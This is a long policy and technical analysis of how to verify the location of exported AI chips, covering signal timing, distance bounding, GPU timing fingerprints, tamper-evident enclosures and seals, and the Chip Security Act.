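Honest operators will sometimes miss these limits, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In Brass and Aarne's example, a packet from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km between points 7,500 km apart. After experimenting with real delays, they guessed that calculations using the speed of light in a vacuum would fail to confirm a true location quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

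A verifier can reduce these failures by learning how delay usually relates to distance, but the resulting estimate is no longer guaranteed. If every route were as indirect as the one from Moscow, a 10-millisecond reply would suggest a distance of about 680 km, but an operator with a straight private fibre could be 1,000 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists such private lines, or dark fibre, among the ways to evade location checks. Dark fibre defeats estimates based on typical delays, but not the 1,500 km bound.

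The chip's signing time also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the bound. If the chip answered as slowly as a Trusted Platform Module, in 300 milliseconds, the bound would be 45,000 km, more than twice the greatest possible distance between two points on Earth. If the verifier subtracted the usual signing time, an operator who made the device sign 10% faster, perhaps by raising its clock speed, would gain 30 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to Beijing and back.

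### Distance bounding

Stefan Brands and David Chaum showed in 1993 how to keep the slow signature out of the timed part. Their method, distance bounding, would work as follows for a chip and a landmark.

1. The chip picks *k* secret random bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ, and sends the landmark a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, which the chip can open later but whose contents it can't change.
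2. The landmark sends a random bit *a*ᵢ, and the chip immediately returns *a*ᵢ ⊕ *m*ᵢ. They do this *k* times, and the landmark times every reply.
3. The chip opens the commitment and signs the whole exchange. Nobody times this step.

A chip that is too far away can reply in time only by sending its answer before *a*ᵢ arrives, so it has to guess, and each guess is right half the time. An impostor beside the landmark receives *a*ᵢ but doesn't have *m*ᵢ, so it also has to guess. Either one passes all *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 rounds.

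A simple circuit can combine two bits in less than a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres. Distance bounding can therefore be very precise over a short direct link. Over the internet, each bit would pass through routers, which would add much longer delays than the circuit. The protocol would still remove the signing time from the measurement.

However, an owner who can find out the secret bits in advance can give them to a computer beside the landmark. That computer replies on time, and the distant chip signs the record afterwards. Distance bounding stops a dishonest owner only if the chip can keep secrets from that owner.

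### Decoys

The speed of light limits how far away the source of a correct answer can be, and this limit is as secure as anything in physics. Locating a chip also requires knowing that the answer came from that chip, which depends on the private key being in it and nowhere else.

Timing stops a simple relay attack. A challenge forwarded from Singapore to a chip in Beijing takes at least 30 milliseconds for the round trip, far over the 13-millisecond limit in the table. As long as the key stays in the chip, the operator has to keep the chip near the landmark.

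If the operator can copy the key, any cheap computer at the permitted site can answer in the chip's place while the chip works elsewhere. The memory attacks of 2025 extracted such keys from Intel's server processors, though not from Nvidia's GPUs. To guard against extraction, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key.

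One decoy could hold the keys of 10,000 chips, but if every chip has its own key, the operator must first extract all 10,000. Smuggling then pays only if extracting a key costs less than the profit on a chip, and advanced AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. A week of laboratory work per key might deter a smuggler, but a few minutes with cheap equipment would not. If the maker keeps copies of the keys, a smuggler could steal those instead.

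Operators can also avoid the check without a decoy. They can divert chips in transit, when the chips are crated and can't respond to a landmark, or they can report chips as broken and sell them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a report of 1,000 failures would be a good reason to visit.

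Even a basic location check could have made the alleged smuggling scheme at Super Micro harder. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the group put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The dummies didn't work, so they couldn't have answered a landmark, and anyone answering for them would have needed the keys or the real chips.

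The verifier also has to protect the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the travel times. That attacker needs neither a decoy nor a fast connection, but still needs a valid signature from the chip.

### Why more landmarks can't replace the key

Measuring a decoy's position from several landmarks in different directions will not expose it if it is at the permitted site. Every measurement will be correct, because the claim is false only about which machine is there.

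Attackers with copies of the key don't need a machine at the permitted site. In 2009 Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved this for any scheme in which the attackers have everything an honest prover has except its position. The attack is easiest to see on a straight line, with a landmark at each end and the claimed position *P* in between.

1. The left landmark sends a message *x* and the right landmark sends *y*, timed to reach *P* together. An honest prover at *P* would compute an answer from both and send it to each landmark.
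2. One attacker waits between the left landmark and *P*, and another between *P* and the right landmark. Each copies the message that reaches them first and sends the copy to the other.
3. Each attacker now has both messages, computes the answer and sends it to the nearest landmark.

If the left attacker is 100 km from *P*, the message *y* passes *P* and reaches this attacker after another 100 km, just when an honest answer from *P* would have passed the same spot. The landmark therefore receives the right answer at exactly the right time, although there is nothing at *P*. Harder computations and stronger ciphers don't help, because the attackers can do whatever the honest prover can.

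Chandran and his co-authors found an exception if the landmarks send bursts of data so large that attackers can't store or forward enough of them. That is hard to assume of a data centre operator. A secret key is a more practical way around the theorem, because it gives the honest prover something the attackers lack. Once the owner has copied the key, the theorem applies again, and adding landmarks only means the owner may need more decoys.

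Harry Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues showed in 2011 that attackers can defeat schemes that use quantum messages too, if they share enough entangled particles beforehand. Quantum messages had seemed to prevent the attack because it relies on copying *x*, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The entanglement lets the attackers carry out the required computation together, with a single exchange of messages, even though neither of them is at *P*.

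Their general attack needs a number of entangled pairs that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the quantum message. Salman Beigi and Robert König later reduced this to exponential growth. For a message of ten quantum bits, leaving out constants, that lowers the number of pairs from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰. Buhrman's group also proved that a secure scheme exists if the attackers share no entanglement. Quantum position verification may therefore be secure against attackers with limited resources, but it needs quantum equipment at the claimed position, and AI chips have ordinary network connections.

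### The case for checking anyway

Brass and Aarne argue that software on existing chips could make smuggling harder at low cost, but they don't claim that their system would be impossible to spoof. They estimate that a scheme limited to export control would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They consider this cheap compared with the chip makers' profits and think such a system could be in place within about a year.

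These sums look small compared with the scale of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a report that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026.

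Feldgoise and his co-authors judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, network-based methods, inventory software, and inspections by post or video all fell short on security, and some had other faults. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them.

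That result supports timing as a first check, but a simulation relies on an assumption about how often smugglers will fool the check. Nobody has good data on this because no large system has yet faced smugglers trying to beat it. Feldgoise also calls the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but have significant shortcomings that the debate has neglected.

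Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays some of these shortcomings from a Tech Times article. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Proving that a chip is within 20 miles of a landmark would require a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be very close. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without affecting any measurement.

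### The Chip Security Act

The version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced would have allowed periodic check-ins with a server, among other mechanisms, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a later version. By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

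The Act wouldn't necessarily lead to signal timing. The committee's version also accepts on-site audits and, as Rehman explains, leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, so a year of stricter audits could satisfy the law.

Supporters treat this flexibility as a strength. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that on-site audits would suit data centres with no internet connection. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, the Heritage Foundation approves of letting companies choose their own method. The CAIS Action Fund's publication *The Chip Security Act* also answers Nvidia's warnings about back doors and kill switches by quoting a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. Signal timing fits this restriction because a landmark needs only a signature from the chip, not the power to switch it off.

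That freedom is a risk because companies profit from selling chips and might choose a check that seldom finds anything. CSET also recommends flexibility at first, but only among methods that meet its four criteria. It would have a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid a conflict of interest.

The Semiconductor Industry Association describes the tracking requirements as new, untested and potentially infeasible. They are new, and "untested" is still fair if it means untested against smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype on Nvidia's H100, but they call it rudimentary. It demonstrated that chips can respond to landmarks, but did not include an attempt to deceive those landmarks.

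The evidence is weakest for "infeasible". Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances contradicts that claim. However, Newsroom America reports that the company's representatives never put the assurances in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm them. Foster also wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone wouldn't settle whether the claim is true.

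Nvidia's actions have since supported him. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies that rent out GPUs outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs but that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. It supports signed reports only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it gives weaker evidence about the older chips that smugglers have already moved. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's timing method also relies on servers that Nvidia runs, the arrangement CSET advises against.

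Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context. A chip that stays in Singapore but does all its work for a banned customer passes every location check. Supporters can reply that this calls for rules on renting chips, which Congress is also considering, and that the authorities can at least cut off the users of a chip in Singapore. The article's other claim, that tracking chips in real time is "simply not feasible at scale", is weaker because it is harder to maintain now that Nvidia's tool covers so many chips.

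### Proof of location or leads for inspectors

These disagreements depend partly on the standard a location check has to meet. A court might want proof that a particular chip was in China, which signal timing will rarely provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has a small staff and needs to decide which of many sites to visit. For that purpose, a check that many smugglers can't afford to beat is useful even if some can.

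Demanding proof could make enforcement worse. Suppose that smugglers have moved 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and that half of the rest can't reply within the strict limit. If inspectors treated every failure as a violation, they would have up to 51,000 suspect chips, of which only about one in 26 had been moved. Chips in the same building share a connection, so one visit might clear thousands of them, but inspectors would still spend most of their time on honest companies. They could work more efficiently by looking for changes, such as a site whose replies suddenly become slower or a group of chips that stops replying.

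Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal timing as the first layer, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also propose random return requests, in which an operator has 24 to 48 hours to send particular chips to an American embassy or a similar office. A decoy computer would not satisfy such a request, because the operator must send the chip itself. If an operator has moved 10% of its chips, a request for 30 random ones will include at least one missing chip 96% of the time.

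The deadline leaves time to move a chip between countries, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require operators to use an established courier, so that shipping records show where each parcel started. A smuggler could still bring a chip back and post it locally, but would repeatedly have to remove it from a working server and get it across a border at short notice.

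Leads are much less useful if the opponent is a government. Brass and Aarne distinguish attackers who fear discovery from those who don't, and say that defending against the second kind calls for "provably secure" hardware or software. A state under a treaty could spend heavily on extracting keys, and could also delay or refuse the inspections that a lead is supposed to trigger. If inspectors get into the building, they can avoid the problem of distance by connecting their own equipment directly to a server, unplugging its other cables and asking each chip to sign a nonce. A computer with copied keys in another room then can't answer, although one hidden inside the server's case still could.

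## Identifying GPUs by timing fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose using hardware fingerprints for location checks, in place of keys that an operator could copy. Two GPUs of the same model differ slightly in how fast their parts run, and ordinary software can measure those differences. Such a fingerprint is in effect a physical unclonable function (PUF), though nobody designed it as one.

An earlier paper, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, 2022), used only code on a web page to distinguish machines with identical hardware and software by the speeds of their GPUs' execution units. It studied how websites track visitors, who have no reason to imitate one another's GPUs, unlike an operator who has moved a chip to a banned country.

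### A race between processor units

Nvidia's H200 has 132 working processor units, which share the chip's memory. Tee and Happel make these units race one another.

1. The verifier sends the chip a seed, a random number that serves as the nonce.
2. From the seed, each unit works out which of its threads will run in each round and how long that thread must wait.
3. After waiting, the thread adds one to a shared counter and records the value it found there, which shows its place in the race.
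4. The units repeat this for many rounds. The list of all the recorded values is the fingerprint.

A unit with a slightly faster path to the counter tends to finish before the others, so the list depends on the chip. It also depends on the seed, so an operator can't reuse an old answer.

Before the chip is sold, a trusted party runs the program on it with many seeds and stores the results. The verifier can check answers only for those seeds, because the scheme is secure only if nobody can calculate a chip's answers. The chip no longer has to hold a secret, but the list of seeds in the verifier's database must stay secret, since an operator who obtained it could record the chip's answer to every seed and load the answers into a decoy.

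Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and 10 runs per seed on each chip, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as references and two as tests. A test run counted as correct if the most similar reference came from the same chip. Single runs were correct 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

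### Stability, distinctness and unforgeability

A fingerprint is stable if the same chip gives nearly the same result later, distinct if other chips give different results, and unforgeable if an attacker can't produce an acceptable result without the chip. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), the international standard for PUFs, also treats steadiness, uniqueness, and resistance to physical copying and to mathematical modelling as separate requirements. Its second part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has a separate test for each, but notes that it may not be possible to quantify all of them.

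The H200 experiment measured how distinct the fingerprints were and how stable they were over a short period. Tee and Happel say they still need to check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. They also expect that establishing security would take repeated red-teaming, in which testers attack the system and the designers respond.

Another type of fingerprint has better evidence of stability. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how many clock cycles each processor unit needs to read from different parts of memory, and recorded the results in a table called a latency map. They mapped five rented GPUs and kept one, an RTX 5090, at full load for six hours while mapping it every minute. A typical unit's average time varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025%, and every map's correlation with the first was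 at least 0.9997. This is strong evidence that one chip's map stays the same for six hours at a steady temperature, but a verifier would need it to stay the same for years.

The same study has much weaker evidence that different chips have distinct fingerprints. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, and a simple classifier matched all 358 rows of the two maps to the right chip. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 units, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting units. The 358 rows also come from only two chips, so they amount to a single comparison. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test doesn't show that chips of the same model differ, and rely on earlier research for that.

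*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two chips of the same model. Their average delays were almost the same, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps of delay across the chip had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier always told them apart. Part of the difference may come from which units Nvidia switched off. The full design has 144 units and the L40 uses 142, so there are 10,296 possible pairs of disabled units. If the maps differed only for this reason and every pair were equally common, each of 100,000 L40s would share its map with about ten others. Alpay and Başaran say that two chips can't show how much a whole population varies.

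They also found that load hardly changed each unit's average delay but did change the finer details of the delays. A program trained on an idle L40 to recognise its individual units was right only 8.5% of the time under load, and 91.4% of the time after retraining on data from a busy chip. A verifier who relied on those details would need reference measurements for each working condition.

### What a test on 24 chips can show

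A set of *n* chips contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that a verifier might confuse, which is 276 pairs for 24 chips and about 5 billion for 100,000. If one pair in a million is too similar to tell apart, a test on 24 chips would almost certainly include no such pair, but a registry of 100,000 chips would contain about 5,000.

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a test with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Tee and Happel's interval matches the one that 240 trials without an error would give. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.25% for 240 trials, while the published interval extends to 1.5% because it is two-sided.

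These trials weren't independent, however, because they came from only 24 chips. If a few chips are unusually hard to identify, repeated runs on other chips won't reveal them. With each chip counted once, the rule shows only that fewer than 12.5% of chips are unusually hard to identify. The true share may be far smaller, but a larger test would be needed to show that.

A location check also differs slightly from finding the closest match. The operator says which chip is answering, and the verifier compares the answer with that chip's references and accepts it if the difference is below some threshold. A looser threshold accepts more impostors but rejects fewer genuine chips. ISO/IEC calls the rates of these two errors the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, and the 98.8% figure measures neither.

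A low false acceptance rate for randomly chosen chips may not be enough, because an operator can choose which chip to substitute. If one chip in 10,000 can pass as a particular H200, an operator with 10,000 spare chips has a 63% chance of having at least one that can.

The rule of three holds only if future trials resemble past ones, so it can't account for such choices. Every run in the experiment came from a real chip executing the program as written.

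### What a 1% speed-up is worth

The race takes about 2.9 seconds. In that time, light could travel to a point 435,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and back. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected computing time, which creates the same problem as subtracting the time of a slow signature.

Computing the fingerprint 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, so over fibre the chip could be another

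0.029 × 200,000 / 2 = 2,900 km

away. A 7% saving would be enough to reach any point on Earth over a direct fibre.

A speed-up of just over 1% would therefore hide a relay from Singapore to Beijing. The real chip would produce the fingerprint, so the operator wouldn't need to forge anything. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might optimise the program or raise the chip's clock speed. They warn that irregular running times could hide extra distance, but they don't report how much the running time varied. To enforce the earlier 13-millisecond limit for Singapore, the verifier would have to predict the running time to well within 0.5%.

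Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, faced the same problem when they used a timed checksum to verify the software on an Nvidia GPU. They required the program to be "time-optimal", with no faster version possible, because an attacker could use any time saved to cheat. They also put the verifier in the same machine as the GPU, assumed that the GPU's clock speed was known, and excluded physical attacks on the chip. A landmark in another country has none of these advantages. Tee and Happel developed their race by trial and error, without understanding the chip's internals in detail, so they have no argument that it is the fastest possible version.

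Shortening the race to 29 milliseconds would help, because even a 10% speed-up would then gain only 290 km. But the race would also have about a hundredth as many rounds, and so provide less information for telling chips apart.

### Measured or merely reported

Alpay and Alpay claim that a latency map stops relay attacks because a proxy near the landmark "does not reproduce the enrolled device's map". *CPU-Auth* (2026) similarly describes hardware fingerprints as far more robust against relays and cloning than software ones, but less secure than dedicated security hardware.

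The proxy doesn't need to match the real GPU's delays, because it can send the same numbers. In Alpay and Alpay's scheme, the verifier receives a summary of the measurements, checks its hash and recalculates the result. The hash shows that nobody has changed the summary since it was made, but not that a GPU produced it. The certificate also includes a hash of the measuring program, which anyone can compute without running the program.

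Alpay and Alpay don't describe a nonce for the map, so an old map would pass. A nonce that selected which entries to measure would add little, because an operator with the chip can record the whole map in advance, and a copy remains useful for as long as the map is stable. The L40 map has 36,352 entries, which fit in a small file, and Alpay and Başaran found a formula with fewer than 800 numbers that accounts for 98% of the variation.

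The certificate also doesn't show that the map and the location measurement came from the same place. Alpay and Alpay located their B200 GPU by timing replies from the host computer's network port, not from the GPU. A proxy could send those replies while the real GPU measured its map in another country.

Alpay and Alpay say that their guarantee isn't tamper-proof, and describe what the certificate checks "for cooperative hosts". The certificate could help a customer find out that a cloud company has supplied the wrong model by mistake, but a cooperative host wouldn't attempt a relay attack.

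A verifier can take measurements itself instead of relying on reported ones. In *Wireless Device Identification with Radiometric Signatures*, Brik, Banerjee and colleagues used a receiver to measure tiny flaws in the signals of 138 wireless network cards, and identified the cards with over 99% accuracy. They called the flaws "unforgeable" because building a new card with the same flaws would be expensive. In 2010 Boris Danev and colleagues showed that an attacker could imitate such fingerprints with a programmable radio, without building a card.

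A verifier can also ask the GPU for work that the verifier can check. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the GPU multiplies large matrices derived from a fresh random number, and the verifier checks both the product and the time taken. An operator can't make up the right product, but any GPU fast enough can calculate it, so the answer doesn't identify a particular chip. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as "heuristic indicators" of how a GPU is being used, not as proofs.

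The seeded race is harder to fake than a fixed map, because every seed needs a new answer. But if each unit's arrival time were just its assigned wait plus a fixed travel time, 132 travel times would determine every race. An attacker could learn them from recorded races, much as attackers learned the delays in arbiter PUFs. In a real GPU, the units also queue and interfere with one another. This may make the races much harder to predict, but Tee and Happel haven't tested whether it does.

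In tests of 16 seeds on 8 GPUs, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. This is good evidence that an old answer won't pass for a new seed, but it isn't evidence that the new answer is unpredictable, because much of the difference may come from the assigned waits, which an attacker can calculate from the seed.

### Would secret functions deter attackers?

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an operator who had defeated all the known ones could still face a new one in the next challenge. This could deter a smuggler, who has to pass every check because one failure might lead to an inspection.

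The verifier can't keep inventing functions, though, because it needs results recorded while a trusted party held the chip. Unless chips go back for another registration, the verifier runs out of functions. Each function also stops being secret once the verifier uses it, because the verifier has to send the program to the operator's chip. Several functions might fail together if they depend on the same travel times, or if a higher clock speed shortens them all. A relay attack requires no knowledge of the function, since the real chip runs it.

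Computer scientists had a similar argument about Genuinity, a 2003 system that tested a remote computer's software with a timed checksum. The checksum included side effects of the processor's operation that were slow to simulate. In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) wrote a malicious version that gave the right checksum and took 35% longer than the legitimate one, close to Genuinity's limit. An attacker who needed more time could use a 3 GHz processor and claim it was a 2 GHz model. The researchers expected that changing the tests would start an arms race in which attackers could always respond to the latest change.

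Kennell and Jamieson (2004) defended their system in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests*, replying that the attack had used a different processor and an incomplete test, and that each real test was a new program, which an attacker would have to analyse before the deadline. These objections were reasonable, but according to Shankar and colleagues, the designers had refused repeated requests for their code, so the critics couldn't try the attack on the real system. Tee and Happel have published their code and data, which makes an independent attack possible.

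### An experiment on forgery

To test unforgeability, an independent team would get the full design and an H200 for a month, with permission to change the chip's software, cooling and clock speed. Before the test, a referee would set the acceptance threshold and time limit using genuine chips, including hot, cold and heavily used ones. The team would then attempt two kinds of forgery.

- **Prediction:** The referee takes the chip away and sends new seeds. The team may answer with any other hardware, including other H200s.
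- **Relay:** The team keeps the chip, but the referee adds a network delay equivalent to 1,500 km. The team succeeds if its answers still arrive within the limit for a nearby chip.

The referee would report how often the verifier accepted the team's answers, and how much time and money each attack took. The team should at least try the most similar chip it can find, a model based on travel times, a neural network trained on recorded races, and a higher clock speed. If all of these failed, a second team should start from the first team's notes. Tee and Happel say that proprietary knowledge of how GPUs work would greatly help such testing, and Nvidia is best placed to supply it.

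## Sealed enclosures and tamper-evident seals

Several proposals would put AI chips in enclosures to protect them from the operators who hold them. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that it was opened, while a tamper-responding one erases its secrets or disables the chip when its sensors detect that it is being opened. Nuclear inspectors have long relied on seals, and banks have long used sealed modules, so there is a record of how such protection fails.

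### A second processor in a sealed box

The most detailed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), combines an enclosure with a guarantee processor, like the device that IFP proposes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in the same enclosure, which would also keep out interposers like those that defeated Intel's and AMD's server chips. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read the data passing between them. It could sign a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If sensors detected tampering, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets on both processors, including the signing key.

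Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for a verifier who wants to know what chips have been doing. The verifier can stop trusting any device that shows signs of having been opened, so an operator who wants to appear compliant has to avoid leaving those signs. Restricting how chips will be used in future is harder, because an operator who no longer minds being caught can break open the enclosure. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before the operator could reach it, for example with a voltage surge.

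This argument works only if inspectors can reach the devices and recognise tampering, and if a few undetected openings do little harm. Petrie and Aarne note that the harm depends on the attacker's aim. Opening one device may be enough to steal a model, while escaping a licensing rule might require opening thousands or millions.

Opening one device might be enough to fake some claims about past use. In flexHEG's method of counting training computation, each device attaches a log to its data, recording the computation that produced that data. An operator who had extracted one device's key could pass a finished model through that device and sign a false log. That log might hide the work of thousands of untouched chips, unless the verifier compared it with the other chips' records.

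AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small modules that banks use. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Technicians also need access for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run at Meta on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If repairs often require opening a box, an operator can disguise tampering as a repair. Larger boxes with spare chips inside would need fewer repairs, but an attacker would gain more from each opening.

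Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that self-destruct when tampered with as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

An enclosure puts one barrier around the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the chip itself. Each block controls an operation the chip needs, such as routing data.

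1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The blocks hold only the authoriser's public key, so there is no secret to extract. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker has to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each attempt to disable a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the attacker would disable all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000.

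The redundancy doesn't help if every block has the same design flaw, so Petrie recommends several independent designs. It also doesn't help if someone steals the authoriser's private key, which can license every chip that accepts it.

In Petrie's design, auditors would check the circuit layout, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for back doors. The design doesn't rely on inspecting chips in use. Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking would have to cost more than $100,000 per chip. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal.

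Chips that run only with permission would also help with hidden data centres, which attestation can't reveal. Baker and colleagues see this as the main attraction of tamper-proof chips, but warn of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

### A design that starts with guards

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies much less on sealed hardware. It considers an agreement between rival states, neither of which trusts chips made by the other. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record hashes of the traffic. The verifier could later pick some of those hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure computer, which would check it without revealing it.

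This design requires guarded premises. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they handle and how the verifier's equipment is wired. Inspectors would check seals and other components at random. Cankaya allows seals and PUFs as extra layers but never as the only defence. He doubts that anyone will soon produce hardware that a highly capable state can't tamper with unnoticed. Such a state could also practise its attacks in secret on copies of the system.

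A data centre's own guards work for the operator, but Cankaya proposes sensors installed by the verifier and vetted guards from diverse backgrounds. Cankaya doesn't say how many altered machines would matter, and asks readers how much secret computing would be enough to defeat a treaty.

### How well seals work

A seal is a tape, cable, bolt or electronic device that should show afterwards whether someone has opened a container. It doesn't keep anyone out. Defeating a seal means opening and resealing the container without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find.

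Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent many years trying to defeat tamper-evident seals. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report on 94 designs, 91 passive and three electronic. The team defeated all of them, in 132 different ways, with tools that one person could carry. A practised attacker needed 4.3 minutes on average, and attacks ranged from three seconds to about two hours. More expensive seals were hardly any better, since each extra dollar added at most about a second to the attack.

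By 2010, Johnston and Warner's team had studied 244 seal designs, 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack time was 43 seconds, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5 (Johnston and Warner, 2010, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*). Repeating an attack typically cost 9 cents.

These figures weaken Petrie and Aarne's argument that, although some seals can be defeated, it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. At 43 seconds each, one person could defeat 1,000 seals in about 12 hours. Altering the chips would take longer, but the seals would add little to the work. The difficulty would have to come mainly from cameras, guards or better enclosures.

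The team openly discusses the record's limits. The attackers practised on many samples, although a real adversary could do the same because manufacturers often give samples away. More seriously, sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors don't know which seals someone has attacked, so the team often had to judge for itself what an inspector would miss. To make that judgement clearer, Johnston and Garcia sorted 289 attacks on 198 designs by how thorough an inspection each would survive, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. For about 15% of the attacks, they knew of no technology that could detect the tampering.

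In one test, 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting product packages that a student had altered using simple methods. The test used consumer packaging, so the result may not apply to inspectors trained on a particular enclosure. Johnston and Warner say that most attacks on seals can be countered simply and cheaply if inspectors know what to look for and get hands-on training.

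Johnston and Warner also propose an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal stores evidence of tampering, which an attacker can repair or hide. An anti-evidence seal starts with a secret and erases it when someone opens the container, so the attacker would have to restore information that no longer exists. FlexHEG's key erasure uses the same principle, and Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal closely matches one of Johnston and Warner's. Anti-evidence seals don't help if the attacker gets past the sensors without triggering them, and Johnston and Warner also list battery life and false alarms as problems.

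### The IBM 4758

The best-known tamper-responding module is the IBM 4758, which banks used to protect encryption keys. It was the first device to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes its shell as a plastic sheet containing four overlapping layers of zigzag conductors. A chemically similar material surrounds the conductors, which makes them hard to find and easy to break. Breaking one erases the keys. Other sensors detect X-rays and cold, because very cold memory can keep its contents for minutes without power. The Cambridge researchers knew of no successful physical attack.

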